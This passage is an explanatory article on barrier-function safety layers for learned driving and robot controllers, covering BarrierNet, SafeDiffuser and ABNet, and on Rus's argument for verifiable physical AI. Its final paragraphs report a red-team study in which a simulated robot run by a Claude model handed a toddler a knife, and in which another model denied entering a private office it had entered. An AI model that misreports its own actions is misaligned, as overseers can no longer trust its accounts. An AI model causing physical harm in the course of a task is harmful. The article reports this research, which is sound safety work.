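The group also tested the system in a 2019 Lexus at a rural site. Snow lay beside the road and ice covered parts of it, so the tyres slipped in ways the layer's model of the car did not include. Sunlight reflecting off the ice made the road's edges hard to see, even for people.

For safety, most of the obstacles were virtual. The software used a map and precise satellite positioning to insert a parked car into the camera image at the right place on the road. The driving network received only the resulting images, not the satellite position. The researchers also ran a minimal test with a real parked car.

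The researchers published example paths instead of crash rates. On sharp bends, the car was more likely to leave the road without the lane constraints. In one obstacle test, the network avoided the virtual car with or without the barrier layer, but left more room with it. In another, the network alone failed to avoid the obstacle, and the layer corrected the error. After one manoeuvre, deep snow at the roadside held the car back even with the steering wheel turned fully left. These examples show that the layer can run on a real car and make useful corrections, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

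### Living with uncertain estimates

Estimation errors caused most of the crashes, so it made sense to tell the controller how uncertain its estimates were. The group tried this on a related problem, keeping a car near the lane centre. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used control Lyapunov functions, which drive an error toward zero, whereas barrier functions keep the state out of a forbidden region. The network also learned when to focus on the car's sideways position and when to focus on its heading. Boeing and the US Office of Naval Research joined the earlier sponsors.

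The network estimated a range of plausible states instead of a single one. The software drew samples from that range, solved a quadratic program for each, and chose the command where the solutions clustered most densely. Solving for 50 samples took 50 milliseconds, compared with 28 milliseconds for one, because the computer processed them together.

In VISTA, the learned controller stayed closer to the lane centre than a plain end-to-end network did. On average, it strayed about two and a half times as far when it worked from images as when it had the true state. A full model predictive controller with the true state did much better than either, but it took about 0.8 seconds to compute each command, which is far too slow for driving.

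Wang and his co-authors then tested the networks on the Lexus at three times of day. Most human interventions came between three and four in the afternoon, when the low sun shone into the camera. In the trials that sunlight disrupted most, accounting for uncertainty reduced the car's average distance from the lane centre from 1.29 to 0.84 metres. However, the method still picks the most likely command rather than one that would be safe for every plausible state.

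A more cautious approach tightens the barrier condition when the estimates are poor. Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, including Ames, trained software to estimate a stereo camera's errors and used those estimates to make a barrier-function controller more robust. The software could adapt to new surroundings without knowing the true distances. Such a guarantee depends on accurate error estimates, which is a weaker requirement than perfect vision but still hard to verify on an unfamiliar road.

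Better vision networks may also narrow the gap. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested safety filters that used image-recognition networks trained beforehand on other data. Some performed nearly as well as filters given the true state, and a few did better. BarrierNet's theorem requires known equations of motion, so it does not apply to these vision-based filters, which learned from data how commands affect safety.

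## 2023 to 2026: generative planners and Rus's case for verifiable physical AI

BarrierNet corrects one command at a time, so it can keep a car away from an obstacle without planning a way past it. In 2023, Rus's group began applying the same mathematics to diffusion planners, which produce a whole path at once.

Engineers train a diffusion planner on recorded paths. The planner starts with a random sequence of positions, called waypoints, and removes the noise in steps until the sequence resembles those recorded paths. Image generators turn random pixels into pictures in much the same way. After the robot takes the first step, the planner makes a new path from the robot's new position. This process does not prevent the planner from placing a waypoint inside a wall.

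### Moving waypoints out of obstacles

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, added a barrier condition to the noise removal itself. Rus was a co-author, and the work appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. At each step, the planner proposes a small shift for every waypoint. SafeDiffuser treats this shift as a command, as if the waypoint were a vehicle that could move in any direction, and requires

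ḃ + ε · b ≥ 0

This is BarrierNet's condition with ε as the penalty, except that ḃ is the change in b per denoising step instead of per second. A quadratic program finds the smallest change to the proposed shifts that satisfies the condition at every waypoint.

BarrierNet's theorem applies only to a machine that starts in the safe set, but a random path almost always starts with some waypoints inside obstacles. At those waypoints b is negative, so the condition forces b to rise. The violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt), where t is the number of steps. If b measures depth inside a wall and ε is 0.1, a waypoint one metre deep is less than a centimetre deep after 50 steps. The bound never reaches zero, but after a few hundred steps the remainder is negligible for a robot.

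The condition can also trap waypoints. If the initial noise puts one waypoint to the left of a pillar while the rest of the path passes on the right, the planner keeps pulling the stray waypoint to the right. But the condition prevents it from crossing the pillar, so it sticks at the edge and the finished path has a jump in it.

Xiao and colleagues offered two remedies that let waypoints cross obstacles while the path is still mostly noise. The first lets the software break the condition with a penalty, but reduces that allowance to zero by the end. It can also run extra steps to clean up the path. The second replaces the limit b ≥ 0 with b ≥ γ, where γ starts low enough for every waypoint to satisfy it and rises to zero by the last step.

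The researchers tested the method in simulation on a maze, a pair of legged robots that had to keep clear of a roof, and an arm with joint limits. The table gives the results for the more complex limits. A negative limit value means a violation.

| Task | Limit value, plain planner | Limit value, SafeDiffuser | Task score, plain planner | Task score, SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.894 | −0.0000005 | 1.016 | 0.762 to 0.806 |
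| Two-legged walker | −4.891 | −0.00000007 | 0.346 | 0.312 |
| One-legged hopper | −1.862 | −0.00000006 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Robot arm | −0.065 | 0.069 | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The researchers attributed the tiny remaining violations to rounding or to the gaps between steps. Clipping stray waypoints back to the boundary worked for simple limits but not for complex ones. Guidance, which nudges the planner away from obstacles without forcing it to avoid them, reduced the walker's violation to −0.326 but did not eliminate it.

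Scores in the maze fell by about a fifth to a quarter, but they varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. The arm did better with the limits than without them, perhaps because the limits stopped its joints from colliding.

The method is also slow. In the maze, each denoising step took 0.106 seconds instead of 0.007, so a path that needs 256 steps takes about 27 seconds instead of two.

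### ABNet: averaging several safety layers

BarrierNet's commands could be jerky when its sensor data were noisy. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, addressed this by running several BarrierNet layers, or heads, side by side. Each head has its own penalty and can concentrate on a different part of the image, such as the left edge of the lane. The output is a weighted average of their commands:

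u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_h u_h

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the network learns them in training.

Averaging the commands of ordinary driving networks can be dangerous, because if one swerves left around a parked car and another swerves right, the average goes straight into it. ABNet can average its heads' commands safely because the barrier condition is linear in the command. In the earlier car-following example with a 50-metre gap, a head with p = 0.2 allows an acceleration of at most −1.2 m/s², and a head with p = 1 allows at most 5 m/s². The average of these limits is 1.9 m/s², which is the limit for p = 0.6. The averaged command therefore also satisfies a barrier condition, and the safety theorem still applies.

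For limits that need two penalties, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, the heads must share the first penalty. By the same reasoning, engineers can merge two trained ABNets and keep the guarantee, so they could train heads for a new skill separately and add them later.

The researchers compared the networks in VISTA, on a road with an obstacle:

| Network | Crash rate | Rate of passing the obstacle | Variation in steering commands |
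|---|---|---|---|
| Plain end-to-end network | 6% | 94% | 0.443 |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 0.724 |
| BarrierNet with uncertainty sampling | 2% | 35% | 0.726 |
| ABNet with 10 heads | 0% | 100% | 0.168 |

BarrierNet mostly avoided crashing by braking hard and stopping in front of the obstacle, the timid behaviour that trainable penalties were supposed to prevent. ABNet learned to steer around it. Xiao and colleagues blamed BarrierNet's remaining crashes on badly learned penalties, which made it easier for the car to break the limit between commands. These rates come from a new experiment, so they are not directly comparable with the 28% crash rate in BarrierNet's own driving tests.

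In a simpler simulation, a robot drove around an obstacle with 10% noise in its inputs. Using 100 heads instead of one reduced the variation in its acceleration commands from 0.047 to 0.013. But averaging only removes errors that differ between heads, so it can't correct a wrong estimate of the obstacle's position that every head relies on. The researchers acknowledged that ABNet still depends on the same assumptions as BarrierNet, including an accurate state estimate.

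### A safe path that the robot can't follow

SafeDiffuser's theorem covers only the waypoints of the finished path. Xiao and colleagues left the stretches between them to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. The theorem also doesn't show that the robot can follow the path. Waypoints can move freely during denoising, so a correction may push one sideways and leave its neighbours where they were, a jump that a real robot can't make because it has momentum. The researchers listed the gap between planning and control among the method's shortcomings.

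*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Each planner was run 100 times on a simulated one-legged hopper with a height limit. SafeDiffuser's plans stayed within the limit, but the violation rate was 85% when the hopper carried them out. The hopper scored 16.6 with SafeDiffuser and 71.2 with the plain planner. SafeDiffuser's violation rate was 19% in a simulated warehouse with a physics engine, and none of its runs succeeded on two tracks for model racing cars.

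Jang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned SafeDiffuser well. However, they also tested an earlier planner that three of them had helped design, and its violation rate on the hopper was even higher, at 99%.

Their new planner produces one step at a time and, like BarrierNet, applies barrier functions to the command that the robot is about to carry out. On the hopper, the planner had no violations and took about 7 milliseconds per action, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser. On one of the racing tracks, however, its violation rate was 20%.

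Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, kept the whole-path approach but repaired the path after every denoising step. Barrier functions first push the path away from obstacles. Model predictive control, the technique behind the group's 2017 driving controller, then adjusts the path so that it satisfies the robot's equations of motion and the safety limits. This second stage can fail to find a solution if it starts from a bad path, which is why the initial push is needed. The researchers reported better safety and success rates than earlier methods with a simulated arm among fixed and moving obstacles. They also ran the method on a physical arm, whereas the SafeDiffuser and Jang experiments were all simulations.

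### Keeping the quadratic program solvable

Constraining the command again means that the quadratic program may again have no solution. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an extended BarrierNet on a score that combines how well the robot does its task with whether the program stays solvable. The tasks can include deadlines, such as reaching an area within five seconds.

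They also proved that a solution exists as long as a safety margin (b in the car-following example) stays strictly above zero. While the margin is positive, the network can raise the penalty until some available command satisfies the condition.

This doesn't help a car that is already too close for braking to keep the margin b positive. In the earlier example of a stopped car that came into view 40 metres ahead, a penalty of 1.4 was enough. If the stopped car appears at 37 metres instead, b starts at 1, and a penalty of 5.6 makes the program solvable. But even under full braking, b turns negative after about 0.2 seconds. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the margin stays positive throughout.

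In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) aimed to make a safety layer unnecessary on the road. They trained a controller in advance so that its own commands satisfy the barrier condition, and derived a guarantee from a finite number of training examples. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of examples grew. Their proof assumes that a safe sequence of commands exists from every starting state in the safe set. That assumption also fails for the car at 37 metres, so engineers would first have to define a smaller safe set that excludes such states. For a robot with many joints, finding that set can be the hardest step.

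Rus co-wrote SafeDiffuser and ABNet but none of these four follow-up papers. Xiao, by then at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, co-wrote the one by Liu and colleagues.

### Rus's public argument about physical AI

Rus publicly describes this work as part of physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the world through robots, vehicles or other machines. In *When AI meets robotics*, an undated Capgemini interview, she said one obstacle to its wider use is that "in the physical world, we cannot have mistakes and hallucinations". She added that safety is harder to guarantee when AI directly controls movement. The other obstacles she listed were the cost of collecting physical data and the poor fit between most AI systems and small computers that must respond in real time.

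Her standard is very demanding. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 errors if it acts as intended 99% of the time. None of the learned controllers in Rus's papers has shown anything close to error-free operation outside a simulator. Her remark makes more sense as a reason to add hard limits than as a description of what the technology can do.

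The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) makes the security case. The World Economic Forum lists the article under Rus's name, but she may not have written every line herself, so the interview is a better guide to her own wording. The article's central point is that a software failure becomes a physical failure once software controls a machine. It gives three examples:

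- An attacker reverses a car's control logic, so that the car slows down when it should speed up.
- A hacked warehouse robot puts the wrong medicine into correctly labelled containers.
- Someone alters a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit.

According to the article, developers are making machines more autonomous faster than they are making them secure, and investment follows the same pattern. More than 30 safety and security standards apply to physical AI, but most were written for predictable machines without AI. The article doesn't measure the gap between autonomy and security, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) gives the claim some support. Of the 121 studies of humanoid robots it reviews, most concentrate on physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards. The review covers what researchers study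 and doesn't measure how secure the robots on sale are.

The article's remedies are security from the design stage onward, common standards, continuous monitoring, stress tests, and hardware limits or mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. In the interview, Rus also asked for transparent and explainable AI, so that people can understand and challenge a machine's decisions. She wants robots to work with people and support human judgement. Neither text includes a call for mathematical proof, even though proofs are central to the research papers.

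The car examples show why a theorem like BarrierNet's would not be enough. An attacker who falsifies the sensor data gives the safety layer a false state, so the layer computes a command that is safe for that state but may be unsafe for the real one. An attacker who reverses commands after they leave the layer bypasses it. A separate speed limiter or emergency brake could still work in both cases if it has its own sensors and wiring. This is similar to parallel autonomy, but with an AI system as the supervised driver.

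Rus has commercial ties that are relevant when she recommends particular technologies, though they don't make her argument wrong. Capgemini published the interview, and its engineering arm helped fund BarrierNet, SafeDiffuser and ABNet. According to the World Economic Forum, Rus also co-founded Liquid AI, Venti Technologies and Themis AI. In the interview she recommended liquid neural networks, a compact design she described as easier to interpret, as a step toward trustworthy AI. She has also co-written two books on the wider subject, *The Heart and the Chip* and *The Mind's Mirror*.

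Rus's remark in the interview that even the most powerful AI models were highly specialised is now out of date. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models that have since planned a rover's route on Mars and beaten dedicated robot models at handling objects. If these models run household robots, the robots will take on many more tasks, and engineers will have to anticipate many more kinds of harm.

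### Harms that are hard to write as a formula

Distance to a parked car is easy to express as a barrier function, but many dangers in a home are not. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident asking a robot to run a "nice and toasty" bath. An engineer could write the barrier function b = 44 − T, where T is the water temperature in degrees Celsius. But the right limit depends on who is getting in, how long they will stay and whether they can feel that the water is too hot. The robot might also obey the temperature limit but still leave a frail person alone in deep water.

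Bhamidipaty and colleagues found similar problems when they put five of Anthropic's Claude AI models in control of a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the same situations in text, and the failures often arose because the models misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figures are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a real home.

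A robot can safely carry a knife across a kitchen if an adult asked for it, but not if a child did. The robot's movements could be identical in both cases, so no limit on speed, force or position would distinguish them. An engineer could require the knife to stay two metres from any child, but the robot would then have to recognise the knife and the child, and recognition is where BarrierNet was weakest. The engineer would also need to think of scissors, medicines and hot drinks. Xiao and colleagues suggested learning safety limits from data when nobody can write them down. The theorem would then guarantee only that the robot obeys the learned limit, which might be wrong.

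The best reply is that hard limits are useful even if they cover only some harms. A valve that mixes in cold water can prevent scalding even if the robot misunderstands the request. Limits on grip force, speed near people and access to certain rooms are also easy to define. Engineers can set these limits cautiously and accept that the robot will sometimes refuse a harmless request, or have it ask a person before it hands over anything sharp. Training, testing and supervision must still address the remaining harms, but a mistake there is less likely to be catastrophic. This fits the article's call for hardware limits that don't depend on the AI's decisions.

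The reply works less well for harms that don't come from movement. In another scenario, the model Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had gone in. Engineers could keep a robot out of the office by treating the room as an obstacle, but no limit on its movements would stop it from giving a false account of where it had been.
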